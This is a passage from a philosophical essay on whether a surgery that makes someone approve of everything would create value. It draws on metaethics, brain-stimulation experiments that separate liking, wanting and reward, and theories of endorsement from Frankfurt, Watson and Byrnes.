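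Blackburn would answer the charge of favouritism by denying that we can judge from anywhere outside our own attitudes. In *An Ethical Dialogue* (Blackburn 2023), a character who shares his view is asked who is to say what is right, and answers "we are!" On Monday, the patient claims that the famine is bad because people are starving, not because Monday's attitudes are special.

This reply doesn't prove that the patient is right on Monday and wrong on Wednesday, since the patient will be just as confident on Wednesday. But if neither set of attitudes has authority over the other, Wednesday's approval gives the patient no reason on Monday to think the operation would create value. Which set to consult when deciding is a practical question that a definition of "good" doesn't answer.

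### Can differently built minds disagree?

If "good" names each speaker's own standard, the patient on Wednesday doesn't contradict the patient on Monday. That seems wrong, because one calls the famine good and the other calls it bad. Koons raises the same difficulty about aliens with very different emotions. We might have to say that they practise "schmorality" rather than morality, and that we and they can only talk past each other.

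Expressivists have the easiest answer, which is that someone who is for sending grain and someone who is against it disagree because they can't both get their way, even if they agree about every fact. *Quasi-realism and Relativism*, a review of a book by Blackburn, objects that different attitudes would then produce different ethics, each with an equal claim to truth. Blackburn considers a dispute over whether people ought to give at least 10% of their income to charity. If he thinks they ought to, he thinks anyone who denies it is wrong, whereas a relativist who says both sides are right avoids saying whether to give the money.

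Defenders of a fixed standard have a harder time. They can hope that human dispositions are similar enough for "good" to mean the same thing for everyone. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, describes the risk if they aren't. There may be no values at all if a value has to appeal to everyone, and different groups will have different values if it only has to appeal to some people.

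Vallentyne mentions that the view could be repaired by tying everyone's use of a moral word to the dispositions of the people who first used it. The patient would then be mistaken on Wednesday, as most of us want to say. But it is hard to see why the dispositions of a language's first speakers should settle moral questions about famine.

Someone with Yudkowsky's view can accept that minds built differently enough are answering different questions. Those minds still come into conflict when one ships grain and the other blocks the port. On Monday, the patient can also correctly call blocking the port wrong, because the patient is using "wrong" with its Monday meaning. But on this view, the patient can't show the grain-blocker that blocking the port is an error by the grain-blocker's own standard.

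### Does a fixed standard leave room for moral progress?

A slave-owner who used his own current opinions as a fixed standard of value would never discover that slavery was wrong. So defenders of a fixed standard need to base it on something deeper than current opinion.

Lewis ties value to what people are disposed to value under ideal conditions. A slave-owner who fully imagined the life of a slave might turn out to have been disposed all along to value everyone's freedom. Yudkowsky can say that people discover more about a standard whose structure they can't see. Blackburn relies on the fact that people have many related attitudes and can use some to criticise others. A politician who refuses to tell lies but cheerfully breaks promises has a "fracture" in his attitudes, and noticing it may lead him to change.

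Koons doubts that Lewis's ideal conditions are enough to determine what is valuable. He thinks everyone's dispositions are shaped by upbringing and moral belief. After imagining everything fully, someone committed to animal rights would probably still condemn eating animals, while someone else might accept painless killing for food. To say which of them has the right dispositions, we would already need to know which moral beliefs should have shaped those dispositions.

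That is a good reason to expect less agreement than Lewis's theory needs if "we" covers everyone. But learning still differs from surgery, because someone who begins to care after visiting a famine camp has found out something about famine, while the surgeon's patient begins to approve without finding out anything.

A change in someone's attitudes can be an improvement even if they learn nothing from it. Suppose a man hates his neighbours for no reason and wishes he didn't. If a pill removed the hatred, he could call that progress by the standard he held before taking it. Holding the standard fixed therefore still allows people to change for the better. It only rules out counting a change as an improvement just because the person approves of it afterwards.

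### Why anti-realism doesn't decide the matter

Two people might both hold anti-realism, the view that nothing would be good or bad without attitudes. One cares most about bliss and accepts the surgeon's offer, while the other cares most about feeding the hungry and refuses it. Both have understood anti-realism correctly, since it doesn't imply that anyone should have the operation or refuse it.

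Muehlhauser would ask the surgeon what "good" means before discussing whether the operation produces more of it. If it means "approved of by the patient on Wednesday", the operation produces a lot of good, but the patient may not care about that kind of good. Muehlhauser also considers Sam Harris's definition, that the better option is the one that tends to increase the well-being of conscious creatures. Well-being depends on minds, but not on anyone's opinion of it. If the Nazis had won the war and persuaded everyone that torturing Jews was moral, the torture would still not have increased average well-being. By this definition, the patient's approval doesn't make the famine any better, although any real happiness from the operation would count in its favour.

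So moral realists may offer the surgeon better support. Some of them hold that pleasure is good regardless of anyone's attitude toward it, and they could recommend the operation even to a patient who disapproved of it both before and after.

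## What brain stimulation shows about pleasure, wanting and reward

Realists who recommend the operation because pleasure is good need it to produce pleasure. Since the 1950s, researchers have stimulated the brains of rats, and of a small number of patients, at sites that seemed to produce a positive response. Their results suggest that this response consists of at least three signals: liking, wanting and reward. The three usually rise together, but an electrode, a drug or a shortage of salt can separate them.

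### Olds and Milner's rats

The psychologist James Olds made the discovery by accident while giving a rat quarter-second bursts of current through an electrode in its brain as it wandered around an open field. According to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *James Olds* (1999), he noticed that the rat kept going back to the place where it had received the last shock. Olds and Milner published the finding in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954).

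In the later experiments, described in Olds (1958), *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, a rat stood in a small box with a pedal just below the only opening, so that it stepped on the pedal whenever it looked out. Each press sent current into the rat's brain for up to half a second, and the rat had to let go and press again to get more. Pressing never brought food or any other outside reward. With the current off, rats pressed about 25 times in the first hour and five times an hour or fewer after that. With the current on and the electrode at a rewarding site, they pressed at least 200 times in the first hour. At the best sites, they learned to press within a minute or two and then pressed once or twice a second.

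How often rats pressed for the current depended heavily on where the electrode was. The rate reached 7,000 presses an hour in one part of the midbrain and often 5,000 in the rear of the hypothalamus, but only about 200 at the front of the forebrain. In an early sample of 76 electrodes, 36 made rats seek the current, 11 made them avoid it, and the other 29 did neither.

One rat with an electrode in its hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Rats with forebrain electrodes seemed to get their fill. One of them pressed 1,000 times whether it had the pedal for an hour a day or for 24 hours.

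Olds considered whether the rats weren't seeking the current, and the cramped box had just made them press the pedal compulsively. So he put the pedal at the end of a maze. On the first day, the rats' first run took over 100 seconds on average. On the next three days, their first run took about 50, 30 and 12 seconds, although they had received no current yet that day that could have made them want more. In another test, rats had to cross a grid that gave them increasingly painful shocks to the feet. Well-fed rats running for brain stimulation tolerated far more pain than rats running for food after 24 hours without any.

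These experiments showed that the rats wanted the current, and that it was a reward in the sense that it strengthened whatever they did to get it. They did not show that the rats enjoyed it. Olds measured how often and how fast the rats sought the current and what they would endure to get it, but a gambler who can't leave a slot machine would also score high on these measures, even if he hated playing.

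Pleasure was still a natural explanation. Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, credits Olds and Milner with having "brought pleasure into the brain". When they began, the leading theory was that a reward is only relief from hunger, pain or some other drive. That theory could not easily explain why rats would work to give their brains additional stimulation. Olds thought that separate sites for reward and punishment gave a physical basis to the older, hedonistic view that behavior is driven by seeking pleasure and avoiding pain.

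### Measuring liking by the face

To find out whether a rat enjoys something, researchers need a measure that doesn't depend on how hard the rat will work for it. They rely on facial reactions, which Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge (2024) describe in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*. Human babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and apes, monkeys and rats make similar faces. An experimenter runs a solution straight into a rat's mouth through a tube and counts the licks and gapes.

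The amount a rat eats is a worse guide to how much it likes the food. As *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* explains, a rat has to approach food and choose to swallow it, so its intake depends on wanting as well as liking.

In the 1980s most researchers thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced pleasure. Berridge agreed and expected drugs that block dopamine to reduce the lip-licking, but they didn't. He and his colleagues then used a toxin to destroy 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant parts of some rats' brains. These rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward. But when an experimenter put sugar solution in their mouths, they licked their lips as much as ordinary rats do.

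The rats' liking could also still change. They gaped at a sweet taste after training turned them against it, and a drug that acts on other brain chemicals made them lick their lips more at a different taste. The lip-licking was therefore unlikely to be just a reflex left over after the damage.

In studies that *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* reviews, rats with extra dopamine ran more eagerly towards sweet food and worked harder for it, but changes to dopamine did not reliably change how much they liked it. *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (Berridge and Robinson, 1998) had already proposed that dopamine supplies "incentive salience", which makes a reward, or a sign of one, attractive and hard to ignore. Incentive salience is the technical name for the kind of wanting that these experiments measure.

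Rats can't report how sugar feels, and some scientists doubt that we can infer it from their facial expressions. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) discusses the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux's view that emotions are always conscious feelings and that science can't determine whether animals have them. Berridge thinks liking and wanting can each occur with or without conscious feeling. If LeDoux is right, the rat experiments separate two kinds of reaction but leave open whether either involves experience.

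This doubt applies less to the evidence from people. Parkinson's disease depletes dopamine, and Robinson and Berridge report that patients' ratings of how much they liked sugar and milkshakes were normal, even if they were apathetic about getting them. Drugs that suppress dopamine likewise lower people's ratings of wanting but not of liking.

People can also work for something without noticing that they want it. In one experiment, cocaine users chose between a button that delivered a dose of cocaine too weak for them to feel and one that delivered salt water. They said both buttons were worthless, and many insisted that they had tried the two equally often, but they had pressed the cocaine button more.

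In a study Berridge describes, thirsty volunteers saw happy, neutral or angry faces flash by too quickly to notice. Their ratings of their own mood didn't change. But those who saw happy faces poured and drank more of a fruit drink, and offered more money for it, than those who saw neutral faces. Angry faces had the opposite effect. The faces made no difference to volunteers who weren't thirsty.

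Edmund Rolls does not accept the separation between liking and wanting, which he calls "apparent" in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025). In his theory, genes or learning make things such as food into goals. A single mechanism then makes an animal work for a goal and produces an emotion when the animal gets or misses it. This explains well why liking and wanting usually go together. Rolls could say that the dopamine-depleted rats still had sugar as a goal but had lost the ability to act on it. Even so, the surgeon could increase one response without changing the other.

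### Dopamine as a prediction error

Reward, the signal that strengthens whatever came just before it, differs from both pleasure and wanting. According to an influential account, bursts of dopamine encode a prediction error, the reward an animal gets minus the reward it expected.

Suppose a light comes on just before a rat receives juice worth 10 units. At first the rat expects nothing, so the error is 10 − 0 = +10. If the rat corrects its expectation by half of each error, it expects 5 units the next time, and the error is 10 − 5 = +5. Its expectation then rises to 7.5, then to 8.75. After many rounds it expects almost 10, and the juice produces almost no error. The rat can't predict the light, so the light now triggers the burst that the juice used to trigger. If the juice then doesn't arrive, the error is about −10.

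The juice may taste as good on the hundredth round as on the first, even though the prediction error has shrunk to almost nothing. So prediction error doesn't measure pleasure. If the surgeon fixed this signal at its maximum, the patient's brain would keep registering that things had just gone better than expected, which need not feel like anything in particular.

The same arithmetic suggests why Olds's rats might have kept pressing. If an electrode produces an error of +10 after every press, whatever the rat expects, the value of pressing rises by 5 each time and never levels off. Real brains presumably have a ceiling, but the rats kept up their pressing rates for months.

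### The salt lever

If wanting came only from learned value, an animal would never want something that had always been unpleasant. Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested this on rats. A metal lever slid into the cage with a particular sound, and then a tube delivered water three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A second lever, with a different sound, came before sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing. The rats learned to nibble the sugar lever and to back away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

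After at least 50 such pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe shortage of sodium, a condition the rats had never been in. The next day the levers appeared again, but no salt or sugar followed. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went up to it and sniffed and nibbled it within seconds. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever didn't change, and they still ignored the third lever.

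At that point the rats had only ever found the salt disgusting. A learner that keeps a single value for each lever, as in the juice example, would give this one a low value and could not raise it without tasting the salt again. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* proposes instead that the brain combines what it has learned about a signal with the body's current state. With made-up numbers, if the lever's learned value is −10 and the sodium shortage adds 15, its value immediately becomes +5.

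The result is compatible with other theories of learning. The rats had learned that the lever meant salt, and an animal that remembers this can reassess the value of salt when its needs change. Dopamine cells also respond to the body's needs. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that when ordinary rats tasted salt, the activity of these cells fell below its usual level, but in sodium-depleted rats it rose even higher than it had for sugar.

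People who cite the salt experiment as a case of wanting without liking tend to leave out that over 80% of the rats also made liking faces at the lever, towards the end of its appearances. When the rats tasted the salt later that day, they made about 40 times as many liking reactions as on any earlier day. They wanted the lever before they had ever enjoyed the salt, but many seem to have found the lever itself pleasant soon after they approached it. A hedonist can say the salt lever is a case of Moore's pleasant thought, in which present pleasure helps to cause the desire.

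A later experiment is harder for the hedonist to explain. The newsletter article *The Erotic Button* describes how David Nguyen and Berridge gave rats access to a rod that delivered a painful shock. Rats normally bury such a rod under bedding. In some rats, the researchers used light to activate the brain's reward circuits whenever the animal came within two centimetres of the rod. These rats flinched at each shock but then touched the rod again, and some chewed it. They preferred the rod to a lever that delivered the brain stimulation without a shock. When the stimulation stopped, they buried the rod.

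Both experiments bear on Garson's reinforcement hedonism, which holds that desires need pleasure to persist. The salt rats don't count against it, because pleasure may have helped keep them at the lever. The shocked rats are a better counterexample, since they kept returning to something that visibly hurt them. But their attraction depended on artificial stimulation, so it shows that desire can persist without pleasure, but not how often it does.

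### Patients with electrodes

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, put electrodes into the brains of 26 severely mentally ill patients between 1950 and 1952. Taylor's *Wireheading* retells some of the cases from a popular book. When Heath stimulated the septal area of a very depressed woman, she asked what in the hell he was doing and said he must be hitting "some goody place". A depressed man with a remote control reportedly stimulated himself 1,500 times an hour, until the staff took the device away. Heath remarked that people who feel good don't stimulate themselves constantly, and that only depressed people respond strongly.

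The woman's outburst is fairly direct evidence of pleasure, but the man's button-pressing is not, and neither was the rats' pressing. Heath similarly found in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), a report on two patients, that people will stimulate parts of their brains at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. One man most often chose a site that irritated him, because each press seemed to bring him close to a memory he couldn't quite grasp. He kept pressing because he wanted the memory, but an observer who only counted his presses would have thought he was feeling intense pleasure.

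Heath's work calls for caution because his patients were very ill and his judgement was poor in at least one later case. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) describes how in 1972 he used pleasurable brain stimulation to try to make a gay man heterosexual.

The best-known case of compulsive use of a brain stimulator is that of a 48-year-old woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her thalamus to treat chronic pain. Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues report in *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (1986) that the current also gave her erotic sensations. She kept the stimulator at 75% of its maximum strength and often added short bursts at full strength, which aroused her but never brought her to orgasm.

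According to the report, as quoted by Mind Hacks, at her worst she stimulated herself all day. She neglected her family and her hygiene, developed an ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial, and tampered with the device to make the stimulation stronger. She continued through episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat, and over two years she became anxious and almost completely inactive. At times she begged others to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she soon demanded it back.

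Portenoy and colleagues concluded that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation. Berridge wrote in an email to the writer of *The Erotic Button* that nobody would sign up for the electrode based on the patient's description of it, and that this leaves a huge gap between a not very pleasant experience and an intense desire to repeat it. But the case report does call her response pleasurable, so it is safer to say that she wanted the stimulation far more than she liked it, rather than that she didn't like it at all.

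Her stated wishes are also unclear, because she asked for two incompatible things. Her pleas to have the device taken away suggest that she did not value the stimulation above her family, though an economist who looked only at her hours of use would conclude that she did. Those pleas involve a desire about her own desires, which neither her pleasure nor her craving can explain.

### "A little happier"

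A 33-year-old German patient with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety made a much calmer request. Doctors had implanted electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a central part of the reward system. When he came to a hospital in Tübingen for a new battery, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried different voltages. Lone Frank's *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, published in Nautilus, gives the man's ratings on a scale from 1 to 10.

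| Setting | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 4 volts | 10 | None at all |
| 5 volts | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts he smiled hugely and said it was like being high on drugs. The two men settled on 3 volts, which left him roughly normal on both scales. The next day he felt fine but asked Synofzik to turn up the voltage, because he felt he needed to be "a little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused and told him that a person should leave room for natural swings in mood. The patient gave in and went home. He later stopped coming to his check-ups, and the doctors lost track of him.

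This man's case suggests that electrodes can produce pleasure as well as craving. The British Psychological Society notes that rats will press a lever for hundreds of hours to stimulate the accumbens, and that the stimulation may cause more wanting than pleasure. But the patient, who had electrodes in the same structure, reported happiness and said he would like more of it. Some of that happiness was probably relief, since his anxiety disappeared at the same setting. But at 5 volts he felt something close to ecstasy while his anxiety was high, so relief can't be the whole explanation.

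The ratings are also evidence that stronger stimulation doesn't always feel better, since the experience became harder to bear as the voltage rose from 4 to 5. And although the man knew what 4 volts felt like, he asked for a modest increase rather than a life of ecstasy.

Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins discussed the case in their 2012 article "How Happy Is Too Happy?". They did not think that raising someone's happiness this way was necessarily unethical, but they objected that nobody had shown it to benefit the person and that the system and the operation cost at least $70,000.

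Specialists disagree about what would happen if more people had such devices. Helen Mayberg, a neurologist who pioneered brain stimulation for depression, told Frank that stimulating the reward system will make people demand more and more current. Thomas Schlaepfer, who stimulates part of that system in depressed patients, said that the worst reaction he has seen to too much current is a tingling feeling, like that of having drunk too much coffee. Both could be right about different sites. Olds's rats pressed the lever without limit for stimulation at some sites, but became satiated at others.

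### Are wireheads happy?

Scott Alexander's essay of that title starts from the observation that people and animals with such devices get upset when someone takes the devices away, and will do anything to get them back. He argues that this shows they want the stimulation, but that they may not enjoy it. The experiments support his main point. If anything, he understates how far wanting and pleasure can separate. He describes rats without wanting as "not especially motivated" to look for food, but the rats with almost no dopamine would not eat at all.

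His warning about the black-market surgeon describes a real risk, but Heath's depressed woman and the Tübingen patient both reported feeling good. The answer to Alexander's question seems to depend on where the electrode is, how strong the current is and who the patient is.

Alexander also uses the science against economists who infer what people value from what they choose. Suppose a man says he values his family more than an iPhone, but works overtime to buy one and has little time left for them. An economist may say that he actually values the phone more. Alexander replies that the man may enjoy his family more but feel more motivated to work and buy phones, so what he says could be sincere and accurate.

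The cocaine users show that people can make choices that don't match anything they feel or report, so we can't rely on the economist's inference. But Alexander's explanation may not fit a particular father, who may have decided that the money matters more this year. We also can't conclude from the science that we should side with liking when it conflicts with wanting. Alexander recognises this, and says that going too far towards liking may just put the probe in a different part of the brain.

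### Muehlhauser's two steps

In *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* (2011), Muehlhauser argues in two steps against the view that all human action aims at pleasure. He first asks people who hold this view whether they would accept a machine that gave them maximal pleasure for the rest of a very long life. Its makers would blast them into deep space so that nobody could interfere. Most people decline, he says, and begin to see that they also want other things, such as visiting Costa Rica or helping the people they love. But people can misread their own desires, so he turns to neuroscience. Wanting and liking have different pathways in the brain and sometimes occur separately, and he concludes from this that we desire more than pleasure.

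Muehlhauser's second step proves less than he thinks, because two processes can have different causes and still have the same aim. He mentions mice with raised dopamine, which work harder for sweet food and resist distractions better but don't like the food more than other mice do. A hedonist can say that these mice want the same pleasure more strongly. To refute hedonism, Muehlhauser needs cases in which an animal or a person pursues something without aiming at the pleasure of it.

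His best example is a 2009 study of rats that were short of salt for the first time in their lives. They had never found intensely salty tastes pleasant, yet they wanted the salt the first time they encountered it while deprived. This refutes the idea that animals want only what they have already enjoyed, but it leaves open whether some pleasure accompanies the wanting. In the later lever experiment, most of the rats did make liking faces. The cocaine users would have supported his case better, since they worked for a dose that gave them no pleasure they could detect.

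A more basic difficulty is that "wanting" in these experiments means incentive salience, which Berridge distinguishes from cognitive desire, the ordinary kind that people can state and plan around. The two normally support each other, but addicts can "want" a drug while sincerely wanting to quit. The cocaine users had no ordinary desire for the weak dose, because they thought it was worthless. So a psychological hedonist can treat their button-pressing as interference from a lower-level system, and still insist that whatever people knowingly desire, they desire for the sake of pleasure. Berridge's remark to Garson about the lack of well-documented human counterexamples fits this reply.

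Muehlhauser's neuroscience is therefore evidence against the crude claim that pleasure drives everything anyone does. For the claim about what people knowingly desire, he has to rely on his first step, which is based on how people respond to imaginary machines. The dying parent's preference for a safe daughter over a calm mind is the same kind of evidence.

### A better machine

One reader of Muehlhauser's essay replied that his argument worked only against a badly designed machine. The reader suggested that people might refuse the machine because it stimulates only liking, and that a proper one would also stimulate wanting and learning.

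Nothing in the science rules out raising wanting and liking together, as a good meal does, even though experimenters can raise wanting without liking. Stimulation can produce what looks like real joy. Discover's *In a New Experiment, Scientists Used Jolts of Electricity* describes a young woman with epilepsy who laughed during brain stimulation and said she was so happy she could cry. Kelly Bijanki, one of the scientists in the room, said that earlier patients had laughed mechanically, with "no content to it", whereas this woman's happiness seemed warm and infectious.

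Building such a machine would be difficult. Wanting seems easier to produce than pleasure, because the brain has several pathways for wanting but has to activate a number of sites together to make something more pleasant. Muehlhauser quotes researchers who found single brain cells that carry liking, wanting and learning signals at different moments. Olds estimated that his electrodes fired every cell within at least half a millimetre of the tip, which is too crude to select one of those signals. But a thought experiment can assume that the surgeon has solved these engineering problems.

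The surgeon would still have to decide what the patient is going to want. In the salt experiment, the new wanting was directed at only one of three levers, so the rats acted on it sensibly. If the machine made the patient want everything equally, they would be unable to choose, as in Byrnes's model. If it made them want the machine, they might spend their days like Portenoy's patient, though with more enjoyment. The most livable version would raise the patient's mood but preserve the differences in how much things pleased them, so they would still like a friend's visit more than a parking fine. That is close to what the Tübingen patient asked for, and much less than the strongest possible "yay" to everything.

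Even a perfect machine would support only the premise that the change produces the most "yay". The argument for the operation also needs the premise that more "yay" is better by the patient's own standards, and adding wanting to liking does not support that. Portenoy's patient seems to have had a good deal of wanting and at least some liking, but she still begged for someone to limit her use of the stimulator.

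## Endorsement, and whether it is only another positive feeling

Portenoy's patient begged other people to limit her use of the stimulator, although she craved the current. Many smokers are in a milder version of her position. Suppose Ruth has a cigarette after dinner most evenings. She looks forward to it and enjoys it, so her wanting and liking agree, but she also wants to stop smoking.

In this section, a "yay" is any positive response. Ruth's brain responds to cigarettes with "yay", yet she doesn't endorse smoking. The reply to the surgeon, that a person can turn down a great many "yays" without making a mistake, relies on this difference. If endorsement is just another "yay", the surgeon may ask why it should overrule the others.

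### Frankfurt's addicts

Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, looked for the difference in the structure of a person's desires. People have first-order desires, such as the desire to smoke, and second-order desires about those desires. Frankfurt used the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be the one that the person acts on.

He illustrated the distinction with a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to know what their craving is like. The doctor wants to want the drug but doesn't want to take it, and he may sensibly put it out of reach in case he starts to crave it. So he has a second-order desire without a second-order volition. Ruth has a second-order volition because she wants to act on her desire to stop smoking rather than on her desire to smoke.

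Frankfurt then imagined three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and fights it, but always fails. He sides with his desire to abstain, so he can say that the force that moves him to take the drug is not his own. The willing addict is delighted to be addicted, and would take steps to restore the craving if it faded. The wanton addict doesn't care which of his desires wins. He may reason carefully about how to get the drug, but he never asks whether he wants his desire for it to move him.

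All three could enjoy the drug equally, so we can't tell from the pleasure which of them a person resembles. Ruth resembles the unwilling addict, though she may have a better chance of stopping.

The surgeon's patient, who would approve equally of smoking and of stopping, is harder to classify. Frankfurt thought an unresolved conflict among second-order desires could leave someone without any second-order volition, and that a severe case "destroys him as a person". The patient would feel no distress about this, but with no preference among their desires, they are closer to the wanton addict than to the willing one, who definitely wants the drug.

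Frankfurt wrote in a footnote that second-order volitions are evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences, and that a person might form them capriciously. He did not claim that they are wise or moral. This makes it hard to see why Ruth's preference about her desires should count for more than her desire for a cigarette.

### Watson's objection

Gary Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) argued that a second-order volition doesn't make a desire more truly a person's own, or at least not for the reason Frankfurt gave. A second-order volition is itself a desire, so it only adds another competing desire to the conflict. Ruth wants to smoke, wants to stop, and wants to act on her desire to stop. She might not care whether that last desire is satisfied. If she needs a third-order desire to back it up, the same problem arises for that desire too.

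Frankfurt anticipated the regress and answered that a person can identify "decisively" with a desire, which leaves no further question. Someone who wholeheartedly wants to concentrate on his work doesn't also need to consider whether he wants to want to want to concentrate. Watson found this arbitrary, because refusing to go any higher doesn't explain why the stopping point has authority. And if commitment is what matters, Ruth can commit herself to not smoking without forming a desire about a desire.

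Watson seems to be right. Suppose that at fifteen Ruth hated the taste of cigarettes but wanted to crave them because her friends did. Her wish to crave them was a second-order desire, but it had less to recommend it than her plain dislike of the taste.

Watson proposed that to value something is to judge it worthwhile. On his account, valuing differs from merely desiring in where the motivation comes from. One person may want to eat because she is hungry, and another because she thinks she needs the nourishment.

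Sometimes people desire things they don't value at all. Watson's example is a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath. She sees no benefit, even a small one, in drowning the child. Ruth's case is less extreme, because she thinks the pleasure of a cigarette is worth something. But she thinks her health is worth more, and her craving is out of proportion to the value she puts on smoking.

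Watson identified a person's values with the aims and principles that they would say, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", make up a good and defensible life. On a Sunday morning, with no craving, Ruth might say that she would rather see her grandchildren grow up than go on smoking. The timing matters because a desire can influence judgement while it lasts. At nine in the evening, Ruth may honestly think that one more cigarette is worth it, and the next day regret having thought so.

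Feeling guilty about something isn't enough to show that one values avoiding it either. Watson described someone whose upbringing makes them recoil from divorce even though they see no reason to stay married. If Ruth's guilt about smoking were only a leftover from her mother's scolding, it would reflect her values no better than her craving does.

Appetites can still matter on this account. Watson pointed out that people value eating partly because they get hungry, and would feel they had lost something if tasteless capsules removed their hunger for good. Ruth can therefore judge that a life with some cravings is better than one with none, and still want to be rid of this particular craving.

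### Valuing without judging

If valuing is a judgement of worth, the surgeon can increase Ruth's pleasure as much as he likes without affecting what she values. But Watson admitted in 1987 that his earlier work "conflates valuing with judging good" (quoted in Kubala, 2017, *Valuing and Believing Valuable*). People can, for example, judge the Icelandic sagas to be great literature and have no interest in them.

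Kubala discusses a richer account by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who says that to value something for its own sake, you have to believe it is worthwhile, tend to feel various emotions about it, feel that those emotions are appropriate, and treat facts about it as reasons when you decide what to do. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson also includes what a person notices. According to *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, she thinks valuing has its own standards for "perception, emotion, deliberation, desire, and conduct". Parents who love their children, for instance, feel alarm when the children are in danger and pride when they do well.

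By these standards, Ruth values her health if she believes it matters, notices a new cough, feels alarmed by it, thinks the alarm is warranted, and takes her health into account when she passes the tobacconist. Her attitude to smoking is different, because she would be upset if the shop stopped selling her brand but would think her reaction silly.

Kubala thinks even Scheffler's account requires too much. His example is Rafael, who considers professional sport a waste of time but gets caught up in the 2008 European Cup while living in Munich. He learns about the players, watches the matches in pubs, and is frustrated when Spain scores against Germany in the final. He feels that his frustration is appropriate, but he would still say that following football isn't worthwhile. Kubala concludes that Rafael values football without believing it valuable, as people do with trashy television shows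 they would be sad to lose.

An obvious objection is that Rafael does think football is valuable for him. Kubala answers that personal value depends on a unique relationship, like the one you have with your own childhood doll, whereas anyone could become attached to football as Rafael has. This is not very convincing, since a hobby can be worth someone's time because of how much they care about it, even if thousands of others do too. But if Kubala is right, a person can value something without judging it to be valuable, through emotions, motivation and a sense that the emotions fit. Valuing then looks much more like feeling than Watson first thought.

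### How Byrnes builds endorsement out of valence

Byrnes goes further and argues that considered judgements of worth are built from valence. If so, endorsement consists of affect, a general term for positive or negative mental states.

In Byrnes's model, the valence that keeps a thought in mind or drives it out is a number attached to the thought, not to the activity the thought is about. For example, in his introduction to the series, the thought of going to the gym to keep a New Year's resolution is attractive, but the thought of going to the loud, cold, smelly gym is not. Byrnes roughly approximates a thought's valence as an average over its parts, weighted toward whatever the person is paying attention to.

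Suppose the taste of a cigarette scores +8 for Ruth, and the picture of herself as someone who still smokes scores −6. If three-quarters of her attention is on the taste and the rest is on her self-image, the thought of smoking scores 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 = +4.5, and she lights up. If those proportions are reversed, it scores 0.25 × 8 − 0.75 × 6 = −2.5, and she doesn't. With these invented numbers, she smokes whenever the taste takes up more than about 43% of her attention.

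The numbers ultimately come from innate drives, which Byrnes describes as genetically specified circuits, mostly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. One makes pain bad, another makes eating when hungry good, and there are probably hundreds more, including social drives connected with compassion, guilt and revenge. A drive only produces a signal in certain situations, so it differs from a goal such as Ruth's goal of living to see her grandchildren grow up, which uses concepts she has learned.

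Learning then spreads valence, as it did from the Twitter notification to opening the site. Ruth's lighter could become appealing this way. Valence also spreads between thoughts. If the idea of a cigarette keeps reminding her of her father's lung disease, the cigarette should gradually become less attractive. The memory of the disease may also become slightly less painful, because valence spreads in both directions.

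The brain also assigns numbers to thoughts about one's own urges. Like Byrnes's smoker, Ruth comes to dislike having the craving. She now has what Frankfurt called a second-order desire, but her brain produced it by the same process it uses to evaluate cigarettes and parking fines.

Careful reflection works the same way on this model. When Ruth tries to decide whether smoking is worth it, she imagines a hospital ward, then what her friends would think, then perhaps tells herself to be honest. Each of these thoughts attracts or repels her, and when they conflict, she has more thoughts. Byrnes argues that a consideration with no valence would not help her decide. If someone told you that your trousers must have an even number of belt loops, because otherwise the number would be odd, you would not see why you should care.

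### How much this explains

In *On Valence*, Carruthers reports that researchers increasingly regard valence as the common currency of intuitive decisions in humans and other animals. This claim is narrower than Byrnes's because it leaves out decisions that people reach by explicit reasoning. Carruthers also argues that valence represents how good or bad something is for an organism in evolutionary terms, and he rejects the theory that it is a command for more of the same experience. If he is right, even Ruth's craving presents the cigarette as good in some crude way, which makes feeling more like judgement.

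The belt-loop example shows that a consideration must have some pull to change what a person does, but not that judging something good consists only of feeling that pull. The reader who admires the Icelandic sagas without wanting to read them judges them good while feeling hardly any pull. Byrnes could answer that the reader finds it appealing to say that the sagas are great, but that is a better explanation of why the reader says so than of what the reader believes.

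Byrnes's claim is also partly a matter of definition. He thinks it should seem almost tautological that we do things exactly when the thought of doing them has positive valence, because he counts every source of motivation towards the total valence, including morbid curiosity and the wish to get something over with. Watson could accept most of this, since he too held that to think something good is to have some desire for it. They disagree about where the desire comes from. Watson thought that judgement can itself be a source of motivation, while Byrnes traces all motivation back to innate drives. Byrnes's account is plausible, but it is a proposal about how the brain works, and the belt-loop example can't confirm it.

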